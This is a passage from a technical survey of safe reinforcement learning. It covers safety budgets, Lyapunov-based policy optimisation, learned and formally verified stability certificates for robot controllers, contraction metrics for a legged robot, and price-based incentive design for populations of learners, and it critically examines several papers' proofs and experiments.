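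For the robot, the right value is λ = 3. Below 3, the best response is always to load up at B and go to C, which costs twice the budget. Above 3, the best response is never to enter C. Suppose λ starts at 0 and rises or falls in each round by 0.8 times the amount over or under budget, which is 0.4 here. The first eight policies then all cost twice the budget. After that, λ alternates between 3.2 and 2.8, and the robot alternates between never entering C and always entering it. Choosing between these two policies by a coin toss at the start of each run would be optimal, with a reward of 1.5 at a cost of 0.5. So the penalty method finds the best policy as an average over rounds, but about half of the policies the robot runs exceed the budget. Safe policy iteration never exceeds the budget, but it gets stuck at a reward of 0.85.

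### The gridworld experiments

Chow and colleagues compared the methods on a grid of 25 × 25 squares that an agent must cross. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the destination gives 1,000. With probability 0.05, a move goes to a random neighbouring square. Some squares contain obstacles, and each step on an obstacle has a safety cost of 1. The standard setting had obstacles on 30% of the grid, a safety budget of 5 and at most 200 steps.

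The first tests gave the algorithms the exact transition probabilities and varied the share of obstacles from 0 to 50%. Safe policy iteration stayed within the budget and earned a good reward throughout. The Lagrangian method was near-optimal in most settings but started to exceed the budget as obstacles became more common. Two other, more conservative approaches stayed safe but earned little more than the baseline. One of them caps the expected safety cost of each step at d₀/T, which is 0.025 here, so the agent can't save its budget for a place where crossing an obstacle would help a lot, as it can with L.

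For a known problem of this size, a single linear program over all states and actions can find the best safe policy exactly. On a 60 × 60 grid, it took over 9,500 seconds. Safe policy iteration was about six times faster, needing 60 cycles of about 25 seconds each, or 25 minutes in total. But a trainer who can wait three hours can use the linear program and be sure the policy is optimal.

The approach is more useful when the transition probabilities are unknown. Neural networks then estimate the current policy's safety cost and the remaining length of the run, and the trainer uses these estimates to compute ε and L. It solves the small linear program in a sample of states and trains a policy network to imitate the solutions. Both the estimates and the imitation introduce errors, so the proof no longer applies to the resulting policy. The tests also started from random policies, which need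 not be safe. Still, once the algorithms found a safe policy, all their later policies stayed safe. Lagrangian training often earned less reward and broke the budget more, even after an extensive search for a good λ.

### Projecting parameters

Solving a program over action probabilities is impractical when actions are continuous, such as a robot's motor torques. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2019) adapts the method to policy gradients. The researchers discount future costs, so the condition becomes d(s) + γE[L(s′)] ≤ L(s), and they use the constant ε = (1 − γ)(d₀ − D_B(s₀)).

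Their first method restricts the parameter update Δ. It replaces the condition in each state with a linear approximation in Δ. Since there are infinitely many states, it then averages these over a sample, which leaves a single requirement:

D(θ) + ⟨∇D(θ), Δ⟩ ≤ d₀,

where D(θ) is the policy's discounted safety cost from the start. The allowed updates again form a half-space, as they did for the welfare gap. But the earlier requirement, ⟨∇V, Δ⟩ ≤ −αV, demanded progress, whereas this one allows Δ = 0 whenever the current policy is within budget. It also gives up the proof, because a condition that holds on average over sampled states may fail in some of them.

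Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, had already reached the same requirement without a Lyapunov function. Their algorithm maximises a local estimate of the reward under this kind of limit and within a trust region, which keeps the average KL divergence between the old and new policies (a measure of how far apart their action probabilities are) at or below a chosen δ. They bound how far one update can overshoot. The new policy's cost is at most

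d₀ + √(2δ) γm/(1 − γ)²,

where m is the largest expected change in future safety cost, over all states, from choosing one action by the new policy and then following the old one. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and m = 0.1, the possible excess is 140. If each step costs at most 1, no policy can have a discounted cost above 100, so the bound guarantees nothing. With the same m, limiting the excess to 1 would require δ to be about 0.0000005.

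Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that keeps every policy within budget and never lowers the reward. It adds a term to the predicted cost to cover the prediction's error, and this term grows as the new policy diverges from the old one. They don't use this update in practice because its steps would be too small when the discount factor γ is close to 1.

### Projecting actions

The second method in the 2019 paper does not change Δ. It corrects each action before the agent takes it, as the robot arm's shield does. Let u be the proposed action, u_B the baseline's action in the same state, and g the gradient of the expected cost with respect to the action, evaluated at u_B. The agent takes the action closest to u that satisfies ⟨g, u − u_B⟩ ≤ ε. The formula that corrects a gradient step also gives this action. (The paper prints a plus sign before the correction, which would push the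 action further past the limit.) The formula becomes the last layer of the policy network, so gradient training takes the correction into account. The allowed change can be small. With γ = 0.99, a budget of 50 and a current cost of 40, ε is 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. If the action is a single number and g = 2, the agent can exceed the baseline's action by at most 0.05.

Chow and colleagues tested both projections on simulated robots, combining them with two standard policy gradient algorithms, DDPG and PPO. DDPG learns from both old and new data, while PPO uses only data from the current policy and penalises large changes to it.

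| Task | Safety cost | Steps per run | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged robot runs | 1 per step above the speed limit | 200 | 50 |
| Point moves in a circle | 1 per step outside a strip | 65 | 7 |
| Point collects apples | 1 per bomb touched | 15 | 4 (DDPG), 2 (PPO) |
| Four-legged robot collects apples | 1 per bomb touched | up to 500 | 10 (DDPG), 5 (PPO) |

These budgets are generous. The running robot is allowed to break its speed limit in a quarter of its steps. The last task has only eight bombs, so if the cost counts each bomb once, a budget of 10 can't restrict anything.

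The paper reports the violations as learning curves. Both projections soon brought the cost below the budget, while Lagrangian training hovered around it and the algorithms without constraints exceeded it. In many cases, the action projection learned faster and violated the budget less than the parameter projection. The Lagrangian method's one clear advantage was on the circle task with DDPG, where it earned much more reward but also exceeded the budget more often. The comparison with constrained policy optimisation is weaker than it looks, because Chow and colleagues used a PPO version that is the same as their own parameter projection and lacks the original's line search, which tries shorter steps if the first one fails.

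In a harder test, a robot with noisy sensors had to navigate indoors to a goal it couldn't see. The safety cost measured its speed during collisions. Every method, including both projections, settled above the budget. Chow and colleagues blame approximation errors, randomness and a budget that was too strict. Errors in the cost estimate are particularly harmful because ε depends on the unused budget. If the network's estimate of the current policy's cost is 10 too low, the condition allows a cost 10 above the budget. They suggest setting a stricter budget than necessary, or ignoring reward after an unsafe update until gradient steps have lowered the cost, though this second remedy acts only once the policy is already unsafe. A real robot using a policy with the action projection later drove 500 metres through an office and avoided furniture and people.

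More recent work often combines Lyapunov functions with barrier functions, which are stricter than a budget because they certify that the agent never enters an unsafe state. In their 2026 review, Kushwaha and Biron identify this combination as the most active area since 2022. The review covers only methods that use a certificate, so it excludes constrained policy optimisation and plain Lagrangian penalties.

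## Certificates learned together with the policy

In the pendulum and delivery robot examples, the Lyapunov function came from physics, an estimate of future cost, or the safety cost of a baseline policy. A designer working on a robot with many joints may have none of these. Researchers therefore train a second neural network to serve as the Lyapunov function while they train the policy. The result is still a certificate over states, so it doesn't show that the policy is the best one.

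### A loss for each violated condition

A network with random parameters violates the Lyapunov conditions in many states, so the trainer turns each condition into a penalty that is zero when the condition holds. With s* for the target and s′ for the state a short time Δt after s, the loss is

mean of [max(0, −V(s)) + max(0, (V(s′) − V(s))/Δt)] + V(s*)².

The first term is positive where V is negative, the second where V rises as the robot moves, and the third if V isn't zero at the target. Gradient descent on V's parameters reduces all three.

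Chang, Roohi and Gao trained neural Lyapunov functions in 2019. According to *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (Long, Cortés and Atanasov, 2025), they checked these functions with a formal solver. Such a check is needed because a low loss does not guarantee that the learned function V is a Lyapunov function. For example, if V = 0 everywhere, all three terms of the loss are zero for any system and any policy. A Lyapunov function must be positive away from the target, but the loss penalises only negative values of V.

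In 2020 Han and colleagues used the critic, the network that estimates a policy's future reward or cost, as the Lyapunov function V. Many reinforcement learning algorithms already train a critic. If the cost is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, so is the total future cost, and training only has to make it fall as the system runs. But the designer must replace the reward with such a cost.

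Chang and Gao (2021), in *Stabilizing Neural Control Using Self-Learned Almost Lyapunov Critics*, added a separate Lyapunov network to PPO. Their method, POLYC, uses "almost Lyapunov" conditions, which allow a few bounded violations. On simulated systems that included a pendulum, a quadrotor and a walking robot, it typically learned faster than PPO and at a speed comparable to soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that maximises reward plus the policy's entropy.

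### Learning from old data

POLYC learns only from the current policy's data. Reusing older data would save time on a real robot, but a stored step from s to s′ came from an old policy's action. Even if V fell during that step, it may rise when the current policy acts in s.

Gill and Constantinescu (2025), in *Off Policy Lyapunov Stability in Reinforcement Learning*, solve this by making V depend on the action too. For a stored step in which action a led from s to s′, their penalty is

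max(0, [V(s′, π(s′)) − V(s, a)]/Δt + κ),

where π(s′) is the action that the current policy would take in s′. The stored step still shows correctly where a leads from s, whichever policy chose a.

The constant κ > 0 is the rate at which V must fall. It rules out V = 0, which now has a loss of κ at every state. But no V can meet the stricter condition everywhere, because V is already zero at the target and can't fall further. The condition can also fail near the target. Under sₜ₊₁ = 0.9sₜ, the agent keeps getting closer to the target without arriving, and a nonnegative V can't fall by a fixed amount infinitely often. Gill and Constantinescu therefore propose training with κ > 0 and certifying with κ = 0. They also list convergence of the training loss to zero as a way to obtain a certificate, but by their own argument this loss can't reach zero.

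The learned V then enters the policy's objective. In SAC, the policy minimises the average of τ log π(a|s) − Q(s, a), where τ is the weight on entropy. Gill and Constantinescu add β times the penalty above. Suppose Δt = 0.05, κ = 0.5 and β = 1, and V is 2 before the policy chooses between two actions. The first action leads to V = 1.98, a fall of 0.4 per second, which is 0.1 less than κ, so its penalty is 0.1. The second leads to V = 1.9, a fall of 2 per second, and has no penalty. If their Q values are 5 and 4.95, the penalty makes the second action the better choice. If the first action's Q value is 5.2 instead, the first is still the better choice, although V falls too slowly.

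The penalty changes the direction of an update but, unlike a projection, doesn't rule out any update. It also depends on a V that changes throughout training, so an update that lowers the current V may raise the next one.

The weight on the penalty matters greatly. *LC-SAC* (2026) compares two ways of adding a Lyapunov condition to SAC. One adds a term to the reward and sets its weight automatically. On quadrotors, this term overwhelmed the task reward and training diverged. The other uses a Lagrange multiplier, as in safety budgets. It reduced violations to a low level and made results more consistent between runs, but slightly lowered average return on aggressive tracking tasks.

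Gill and Constantinescu tested their version of SAC on a pendulum that sometimes has to swing back and forth to reach the top. Over ten random seeds and 100,000 training steps, it reached a higher reward and converged in fewer steps than SAC, PPO, POLYC and LAC, the method of Han and colleagues. After training, it also held the pendulum closest to upright. V still rose at some states along the simulated runs, though less often than with POLYC or LAC. The almost Lyapunov conditions might allow these violations, but Gill and Constantinescu discuss the region of attraction only for the case where those conditions have been validated. They also used the learned V with PPO on a simulated quadrotor with 13 state variables and report better performance there too.

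### Stability labels and importance weights

A single step gives little information about whether a robot will settle. *MSACL* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses stored sequences of n steps, with a recommended default of n = 20. It requires V to lie between ‖x‖² and 2‖x‖², where ‖x‖ is the distance from the target, and to fall by at least 15% per step. After k steps, V is then at most 0.85ᵏ times its starting value, and the distance is at most √2 × 0.85^(k/2) times its starting value. The bound on distance is 1.30 times the starting distance after one step, 0.94 times after five and 0.30 times after nineteen.

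Each later state in a sequence gets the label +1 if its distance is within this bound and −1 otherwise. The loss is positive if a state labelled +1 has V above 0.85ᵏ times the value of V at the start of the sequence, or if a state labelled −1 has V below that level.

The negative labels teach V little that its bounds don't already imply. If V lies between ‖x‖² and 2‖x‖², a state that is too far away satisfies

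V(xₖ) ≥ ‖xₖ‖² > 2 × 0.85ᵏ‖x₀‖² ≥ 0.85ᵏV(x₀),

so its loss is already zero. In effect, the labels drop the demand that V fall wherever the robot failed to approach the target fast enough. A low loss is therefore no evidence of stability. If the distance from the target grew by 40% at every step, all labels would be −1 and V = 1.5‖x‖² would have zero loss.

Old sequences also need a correction for changes in the policy. Zhang and colleagues weight each state's loss by the product, over the preceding actions, of min(1, new probability/old probability). If the current policy is half as likely to take the first action and three times as likely to take the second, the next state's weight is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The cap at 1 keeps a few sequences from dominating the loss. But if every action is 10% less likely than before, a state nineteen steps into the sequence has a weight of only 0.14.

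The pressure towards stability comes from the policy's objective. Zhang and colleagues define a stability advantage,

0.85ᵏV(x₀) − V(xₖ),

which is positive when V has fallen faster than required. They average it over k, with less weight on later steps, and add it to SAC's objective. As in PPO, they limit how much the objective can gain from changing the probability of an action. If V falls from 10 to 9 in one step, the advantage is 8.5 − 9 = −0.5, so the update makes the action less likely unless its Q value outweighs this.

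Each algorithm was trained five times on six simulated tasks, and the run with the highest reward was tested from 100 starting states. The table gives the share of starts from which the robot came within 0.01 of its target.

| Task | MSACL | SAC | PPO | LAC | POLYC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | 98% | 74% | 0% | 78% | 69% |
| Ducted fan | 100% | 95% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
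| Two-joint arm | 100% | 67% | 48% | 100% | 60% |
| Car following a path | 99% | 85% | 85% | 17% | 90% |
| Quadrotor following a path | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Picking the best of five runs hides how often training fails. The quadrotor also didn't stay within 0.01 of its target. On average, it first came that close after about 50 steps and was within that distance for 620 of the remaining 950 or so.

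Longer sequences usually helped. The quadrotor never came within 0.2 of its target with n = 1 or n = 5, but it came within 0.01 from every starting point with n = 15 or n = 20. On the ducted fan, however, the success rate fell from 100% at n = 15 to 95% at n = 20. Comparisons with n = 1 don't isolate the benefit of longer sequences, because n = 1 leaves no later states to label and so also removes the Lyapunov terms.

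Zhang and colleagues also tested the trained policies with noise, altered physical constants and new paths. A quadrotor trained only on a horizontal helix followed a vertical one with an error that settled around 0.02. They acknowledge that the method does not formally guarantee stability and that its learned V is an empirical approximation.

### Decrease on average over several steps

A learned policy may bring a robot to its target even though a given V rises at some steps. Long and colleagues therefore use a weaker condition, which they take from earlier work on predictive control. For some number of steps m and nonnegative weights σ₁, …, σₘ that average at least 1, every state except the target must satisfy

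(σ₁V(s₁) + σ₂V(s₂) + … + σₘV(sₘ))/m < V(s),

where s₁, …, sₘ are the next m states. The ordinary condition is the case m = 1 with a weight of 1.

Suppose the state is a pair of numbers (a, b), each step turns it into (0.7b, a), and V = |a| + 1.2|b|. The fourth column of the table is the weighted average of the next two values of V, with weights 0.4 and 1.6.

| Step | State | V | Weighted average | V plus 0.8 times the next V |
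|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (10, 0) | 10.0 | 8.0 | 19.6 |
| 1 | (0, 10) | 12.0 | 8.1 | 17.6 |
| 2 | (7, 0) | 7.0 | 5.6 | 13.7 |
| 3 | (0, 7) | 8.4 | 5.7 | 12.3 |
| 4 | (4.9, 0) | 4.9 | 3.9 | 9.6 |

V fails the one-step test at steps 0 and 2, where it rises from 10 to 12 and from 7 to 8.4. It passes the two-step test at every step because the weighted average is always below the current value of V.

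Because the weights average at least 1, the condition can hold only if at least one of the next m values is below the current one. Reapplying the condition from each such lower state gives a decreasing sequence of values at most m steps apart. Long and colleagues use this sequence to prove that the system converges to its target.

But V can rise a lot in between. With weights 0.4 and 1.6, the condition allows the next V to be almost five times the current one, as long as the one after it is small enough. A robot that starts in the region V ≤ ρ will reach the target but may leave the region on the way. Long and colleagues acknowledge this. Leaving the region matters if the robot could damage something outside it.

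The last column of the table shows that this example has an ordinary Lyapunov function. If the two weights are constant and add up to 2, the function V(s) + (σ₂/2)V(s₁) falls at each step by exactly the margin with which V passes the two-step test. At step 0, the fall and the margin are both 2. Long and colleagues' appendix gives a different formula, V(s) + βV(s₁) with β below 0.2 for these weights, but it fails on this example, rising from 11.2 to 12.7 at the first step when β = 0.1.

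A different V could pass the one-step test. For V = a² + 0.7b², the next value is 0.49b² + 0.7a², which equals 0.7V. The multi-step condition is useful because a trainer who doesn't know such a function can more easily find one that works on average.

Long and colleagues demonstrate this with value functions, which can fail as Lyapunov functions when the trainer discounts future costs. For the system xₜ₊₁ = 2xₜ + uₜ with per-step cost x² + u², the best policy is stable if the discount factor γ is above 1/3. An earlier method adds a correction to the value function, but its one-step test proves stability only for γ above 0.809. A two-step test with the best weights lowers this limit to 0.623, and with more steps the limit approaches 1/3. The gap comes from how these methods build the certificate, because the function x² passes the one-step test whenever the policy is stable.

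For neural policies, the researchers leave the trained policy unchanged and learn only V and the weights. They build V as

V(x) = |J(x) − J(0)| + |φ(x) − φ(0)| + 0.01‖x‖²,

where J is the policy's learned value function and φ is a new network. This V is zero at the target and positive elsewhere for any choice of φ, so training only has to enforce the decrease.

They applied this method to a pendulum and to a pole on a cart, both of which start hanging down and have to swing up. The pendulum's motor can exert only a fifth of the torque needed to hold it horizontal. With m = 15, the condition held at all 10,000 test states for policies from three algorithms. With m = 20, it held at all 1,000,000 test states for two cart-pole policies.

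### From samples to a proof

These tests are strong evidence of stability but don't prove it. If a researcher tests 10,000 states drawn independently at random and all of them pass, then with 95% confidence fewer than 0.03% of all states fail. But the robot doesn't visit states at random, and many of its runs may pass through the states that fail. Long and colleagues also excluded states within 0.05 of the target for the pendulum and within 0.5 for the cart, because trained policies often settle near the target instead of reaching it.

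In a second set of experiments, Long and colleagues train a policy and V together. They use gradient steps to search for states where V violates the condition most, and add these counterexamples to the training data. They also lower V at states outside the region V ≤ ρ, so that the region grows. Finding no counterexample does not prove that the condition holds, because the search may have missed one.

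A verifier instead computes bounds that hold for whole boxes of states. For example, suppose xₜ₊₁ = 0.9xₜ and V = x². For x between 1 and 2, the next V is at most 0.81 × 4 = 3.24 and the present V is at least 1. These bounds don't show that V falls, because they come from different ends of the interval. For x between 1 and 1.1, the next V is at most 0.9801 and the present V is at least 1, so V falls everywhere in that interval. Seven intervals narrow enough for the bounds to show a decrease can cover the range from 1 to 2.

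Like the grid test for the pendulum, this method fails very close to the target, so verifiers often exclude a small area there or treat it separately. For neural networks, Long and colleagues use α,β-CROWN, a verifier that computes tighter bounds and splits a box when the bounds are inconclusive.

They proved stability for three systems. The table gives the volume of the region for which the proof holds.

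| System | State variables | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 42.9 | 76.7 | 89.6 |
| Vehicle following a circle | 2 | 21.8 | 23.4 | 23.9 |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | 103.3 | 109.5 | 113.5 |

The multi-step condition more than doubled the pendulum's region but enlarged the other two by only about 10%. Even with m = 3, the quadrotor's region fills about 4% of the box of states the researchers searched. Verification also takes longer with more steps, because the verifier must bound every intermediate state.

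The verified problems are much easier than those the researchers checked only by sampling. In the verified pendulum problem, the motor can exert about eight times the torque needed to hold the pendulum horizontal, so it never has to swing it back and forth. The policy networks have only eight units per layer, and the weights σ are fixed numbers. Long and colleagues say that verifying learned weights, V and a neural policy together is still too hard for existing tools. The proofs apply to the discrete-time equations of motion, so they would cover a real machine only as far as it follows those equations.

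### Proofs by sums of squares

Another kind of proof applies when V and the dynamics are polynomials. A sum of squares can't be negative, so writing a polynomial as one proves that it is nonnegative. For example, x² − 2xy + 2y² equals (x − y)² + y². If the polynomial needs to be nonnegative only within some region, the sum can also include squares multiplied by polynomials that are nonnegative there. Suppose x changes at the rate −x + x³ and V = x². Then V falls at the rate 2x²(1 − x²), where x² is a square and 1 − x² is positive when |x| < 1, so V falls throughout that interval except at zero.

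A computer finds such expressions by searching for a matrix with no negative eigenvalues, which is a convex problem called a semidefinite program. For polynomials of degree 4 in n variables, the matrix has (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 rows, or 28 for n = 6 and 5,151 for n = 100. If each variable interacts with only a few others, many small matrices can replace the large one. The method can fail even when V decreases everywhere, because some nonnegative polynomials are not sums of squares.

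*Sparse Sum-of-Squares Layers for Certified Learning* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) puts this program inside the training loop. For a given policy, the program returns a margin γ and a proof that V falls at a rate of at least γ throughout a chosen region. γ can be positive only if the target lies outside the region. The trainer differentiates γ with respect to the policy's parameters and updates them to increase γ. If the constraints are fixed, the trainer can compute the derivative from the program's current solution alone, without solving the program again for each parameter.

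Gursoy and Mansard compared three ways to train controllers for a single pendulum and for chains of two and three coupled pendulums. One method trained on γ itself, one trained on violations at a grid of sampled states, and one used no certificate during training. They then tried to certify all the controllers.

| Pendulums | Training signal | Mean margin γ | Share certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | certified margin | 0.0274 | 100% |
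| 1 | sampled violations | 0.0234 | 100% |
| 1 | no certificate | −0.7957 | 20% |
| 2 | certified margin | 0.0036 | 100% |
| 2 | sampled violations | 0.0024 | 100% |
| 2 | no certificate | 0.0019 | 100% |
| 3 | certified margin | 0.0021 | 100% |
| 3 | sampled violations | 0.0014 | 100% |
| 3 | no certificate | 0.0014 | 100% |

The results for one and two pendulums are averages over five random seeds, while those for three come from a short check. Training on samples was enough for a proof in every case, and training on γ only increased the margin by an amount Gursoy and Mansard call modest. Every controller for the longer chains passed even when trained without a certificate, so those tests can't show whether certificate training makes proofs easier to obtain.

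A separate design task showed a larger difference. A network had to propose designs with a certified minimum improvement, including for problems larger than those in training. On the largest problems, all 30 designs from certificate training met the requirement, while 12 of the 30 from sample training did not. All 12 failures came from two of the five sample-training runs, so a trainer who uses samples needs a proof afterwards to find out whether a given run succeeded.

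Gursoy and Mansard also computed certificates for chains of up to eight coupled oscillators, or sixteen state variables, but the chains had no learned controller. Sparse programs are practical for such chains because each oscillator affects only its neighbours. A walking robot's joints are less independent, since moving one leg can shift the whole body.

### A contraction metric for a legged robot

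A legged robot often has no single resting state to reach. In *ContractionPPO*, Zinage, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2026) therefore try to make its trajectories converge toward one another (contract), so that the robot returns to its intended motion after a push.

Whether two runs approach each other at every step depends on how we measure distance. In the earlier example, where (a, b) becomes (0.7b, a), runs that start at (10, 0) and (0, 0) are still 10 apart after one step. If we instead define the squared distance as a² + 0.7b², it shrinks by exactly 30% at every step. ContractionPPO trains a network to find such a measure, which may vary with the state x. The network outputs a matrix Θ(x), and the method computes M(x) = Θ(x)ᵀΘ(x). For an error e between the actual and intended states, the squared distance is V = eᵀM(x)e, which can't be negative.

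The contraction loss is

max(0, (rate of change of V + αV)/V + ε),

where α is the required rate of contraction and ε is a safety margin. Two more penalties keep the eigenvalues of M between fixed limits, so that the distance can't vanish or grow without bound. The trainer adds these terms to PPO's loss, with a weight of 0.01 on the contraction loss. In simulation, the metric network also receives the body's position and velocity, which the policy can't observe. The real robot runs only the policy, so nothing checks the contraction condition while it moves.

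Zinage and colleagues trained a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1, to do a handstand on a moving platform while staying inside a circle of radius 0.8 metres. Training on 4,096 simulated robots in parallel took about two hours. The paper's table gives the failure rates over 2,500 episodes as 0% for ContractionPPO, 20% for RMA (a method that adapts to changes in terrain and load), 99% for PPO, and 100% for TumblerNet. The text gives them as 10%, 38%, 89% and 100%, and the paper does not explain the difference. ContractionPPO has the lowest failure rate in both.

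The robot failed every time when the metric was fixed at M = I, which suggests that much of the benefit depends on learning a suitable metric. In a wind tunnel, the real robot stayed inside the circle at wind speeds of up to 9.6 metres per second, although its training had not included such wind. The researchers also used the method to balance a Booster T1 humanoid robot on a moving platform.

The paper's main theorem has a sign error, so it doesn't support the claim that the resulting controller is certified. The required condition contains +α, since faster contraction is harder to achieve, but the theorem's bound contains −α. Any system therefore passes if α is large enough. For example, if x changes at the rate x, the distance between two runs grows exponentially. With M = 1, the theorem's bound is 2 − α, which is negative for α = 3, so this system would count as contracting. With the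 correct sign, the bound is a sum of nonnegative constants and α, so it is never negative and can't certify any system. The experiments are still evidence that the method makes the robot more robust.

Verifying the Go1's controller would be far harder than verifying any controller that Long and colleagues or Gursoy and Mansard verified. Their largest learned controllers, for the planar quadrotor and the chain of three pendulums, each act on six state variables. The Go1 has twelve motorised joints, whose angles and velocities alone add up to 24 state variables. The number of boxes to check can grow exponentially with the number of variables, as the number of grid points did in Berkenkamp and colleagues' method.

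## Incentives that steer many learners toward the social optimum

In the settings covered so far, one trainer has controlled one agent's policy. Drivers, firms and other people's software also learn, but no single trainer can set their parameters. A planner can often change their incentives instead, for example with a toll or a subsidy. If every agent keeps adjusting its behaviour in its own interest, the planner must find the prices at which these adjustments lead to the best joint behaviour. Welfare is then an explicit function of what all the agents do. The state consists of the agents' behaviour and the prices, and the planner controls only the change in prices.

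### Two agents and a price

Suppose two agents each choose an activity level x. An agent gains x − x²/2 from its own activity, and each unit reduces the other agent's payoff by 0.5. Without a price on activity, each agent chooses x = 1, which maximizes its own gain. Including the harm to the other agent, each agent's activity adds x − x²/2 − 0.5x to total welfare, which is highest when both choose x = 0.5.

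Now the planner charges p per unit of activity. An agent that maximises x − x²/2 − px chooses x = 1 − p, so the right price is 0.5. A planner who doesn't know this formula can still find the price by raising it when activity is above 0.5 and lowering it when activity is below:

p ← p + β(x − 0.5).

Since x = 1 − p, each step multiplies the distance between p and 0.5 by 1 − β. The two agents' combined welfare gap is (x − 0.5)² = (0.5 − p)², so each step multiplies the gap by (1 − β)², or 0.64 for β = 0.2.

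| Price changes | Price | Activity | Welfare gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.027 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.003 |

The welfare gap ignores the charges themselves, since they only move money from the agents to the planner.

### The social-gradient method

Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Incentive Design without Hypergradients*, extend this rule to any number of agents. Let Φ(x) be the social cost of the joint behaviour x, the negative of welfare. Let x*(p) be the Nash equilibrium at prices p, the joint behaviour from which no agent gains by deviating alone. Prices change at the rate

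dp/dt = ∇Φ(x*(p)).

An agent's price therefore rises if a small increase in its activity would raise the social cost. In the two-agent example, each agent's component of the gradient is x − 0.5, which gives the rule above.

The Lyapunov function V(p) is the welfare gap at the equilibrium for prices p. Ordinary gradient descent on V requires the matrix Dx*(p), which describes how the equilibrium responds to each price. The planner can't compute this matrix because it depends on the agents' private costs. Vasileiou and colleagues leave it out of the update, so it appears only in the proof:

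dV/dt = ∇Φᵀ Dx*(p) ∇Φ.

Let J be the matrix that describes how each agent's marginal cost responds to everyone's activity. The proof assumes that, for some m > 0, vᵀJv ≥ (m/2)‖v‖² for every v. Roughly, this means that each agent's marginal cost responds more to its own activity than to others'. The equilibrium is then unique. Because Dx* = −J⁻¹, raising a set of prices lowers the corresponding activities on balance for any private costs that satisfy this assumption, and dV/dt is negative unless ∇Φ = 0.

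The paper proves convergence without stating a rate, but its assumptions imply one. Φ is strongly convex with some constant μ, so it satisfies gradient domination. If σ is the smallest factor by which a price change moves behaviour, V shrinks exponentially at a rate of at least mμσ². In the two-agent example, this bound is 2, which is also the exact rate. In general, m and σ depend on private costs, so the planner knows that such a rate exists but doesn't know its value.

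The theorem covers only starts where the gap is smaller than anywhere on the boundary of the allowed behaviour, which is narrower than the convergence from any starting price stated in the introduction. In the two-agent example, if activity can't be negative, the point with one agent at 0 and the other at 0.5 is on the boundary and has a gap of 0.125. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the unpriced start, where the gap is 0.25, even though the rule converges from there.

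### Agents that learn more slowly than prices change

Real agents take time to reach an equilibrium, so the planner has to use their current behaviour in place of x*(p). Vasileiou and colleagues prove that behaviour and prices still converge to the optimum if the agents would reach the equilibrium at any fixed prices and the price steps become ever smaller relative to the agents' learning steps. The price steps must also shrink slowly enough that they add up to infinity.

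The two-agent example shows why relative speed matters. If the agents close only a tenth of the distance to their best choice at each step, while β stays at 0.2, the price keeps rising as long as activity is above 0.5. It peaks at about 0.90 after 14 steps, and activity falls to 0.31 by step 23. The welfare gap, which had almost vanished, rises back to 0.04. The oscillation disappears if β is below 0.025, a quarter of the agents' learning rate, but convergence is then much slower.

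The planner also needs a region of prices within which V stays below a safe level, and it skips any change that would move prices outside that region. The proof shows that these skips don't prevent convergence. But the region's shape depends on the agents' private costs, which the method is supposed to work without. Vasileiou and colleagues call this a necessary compromise and suggest using a conservative estimate of the region.

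The experiments used a five-player network game with 100 random starts and two learning rules, and a two-player game with a third rule. Prices converged to the optimum. In the two-player game, price steps that shrank only slightly faster than the learning steps left a larger bias in the prices, while steps that shrank much faster slowed progress. The tests satisfy the theorem's assumptions by design, so they don't show what happens when an assumption fails.

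### If the social cost is wrong or there are several equilibria

In both test games, the social cost was half the squared distance from a target that the planner already knew. A planner who has the wrong social cost steers the learners just as reliably to the wrong outcome. If the planner in the two-agent example thinks each unit causes 0.3 of harm instead of 0.5, the price settles at 0.3 and activity at 0.7. The planner's own Lyapunov function falls to zero, while the true welfare gap stays at 0.04.

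A unique equilibrium is also a substantial assumption. Suppose two agents each choose an activity x between 0 and 1, and each agent's payoff is x − x²/2 minus twice the product of the two activities. Without prices, the game has three equilibria, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1/3, 1/3). Which one the agents reach depends on where they start, so a price no longer determines their behaviour. At (1/3, 1/3), charging only the first agent more would raise its equilibrium activity, so the social gradient can point the wrong way.

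### One Lyapunov function for many learning rules

V(p) describes agents that are already at equilibrium. Jeng and Martins (2026), in *Learning in Large Populations With Anticipatory Payoffs*, construct a function that falls while a large population is still learning. Let x list the shares of people who use each strategy, and let F(x) list the strategies' payoffs. In the simplest case, F is the gradient of a single function f, called a potential. The Lyapunov function is then L = max f − f(x), and

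dL/dt = −⟨F(x), dx/dt⟩.

The inner product is positive whenever people move, on balance, towards strategies with higher payoffs. Jeng and Martins require that a learning rule produce such movement, and that the population stop moving only when everyone uses a best available strategy. L falls under any rule that meets both requirements, at a speed that depends on the rule.

A planner can therefore certify convergence without knowing how people learn, even if different people use different methods. The function also limits the shortfall before convergence, since f(x) can never fall further below its maximum than the starting value of L. An earlier result for the same rules proved only that the population eventually converges. The class excludes pure imitation, because imitators never adopt a strategy that nobody uses, but it includes imitation combined with a small amount of direct comparison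 between payoffs. If f has several peaks, the population may settle on a lower one.

This certificate establishes convergence to equilibrium, which need not be the social optimum. In one of the paper's examples, drivers choose among three routes and pay a toll where congestion is growing. L gains a second term that measures how far traffic is from its recent average. The toll damps swings in traffic but vanishes once traffic settles, so it leaves the equilibrium unchanged, with a delay of 8 on every route. A split of about 46%, 41% and 13% would lower the average delay to 7.72, but drivers who start at this split drift away from it, and L decreases throughout.

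If a different toll charged drivers for the delay they cause others, the negative of total delay would become the potential, and the same theorem would certify the better split. Similarly, the price of 0.5 makes total welfare the potential for the two agents, because each agent's net gain from a little more activity then equals the effect on total welfare. At that price, the welfare gap falls under any rule that moves agents in the direction that raises their own payoff.

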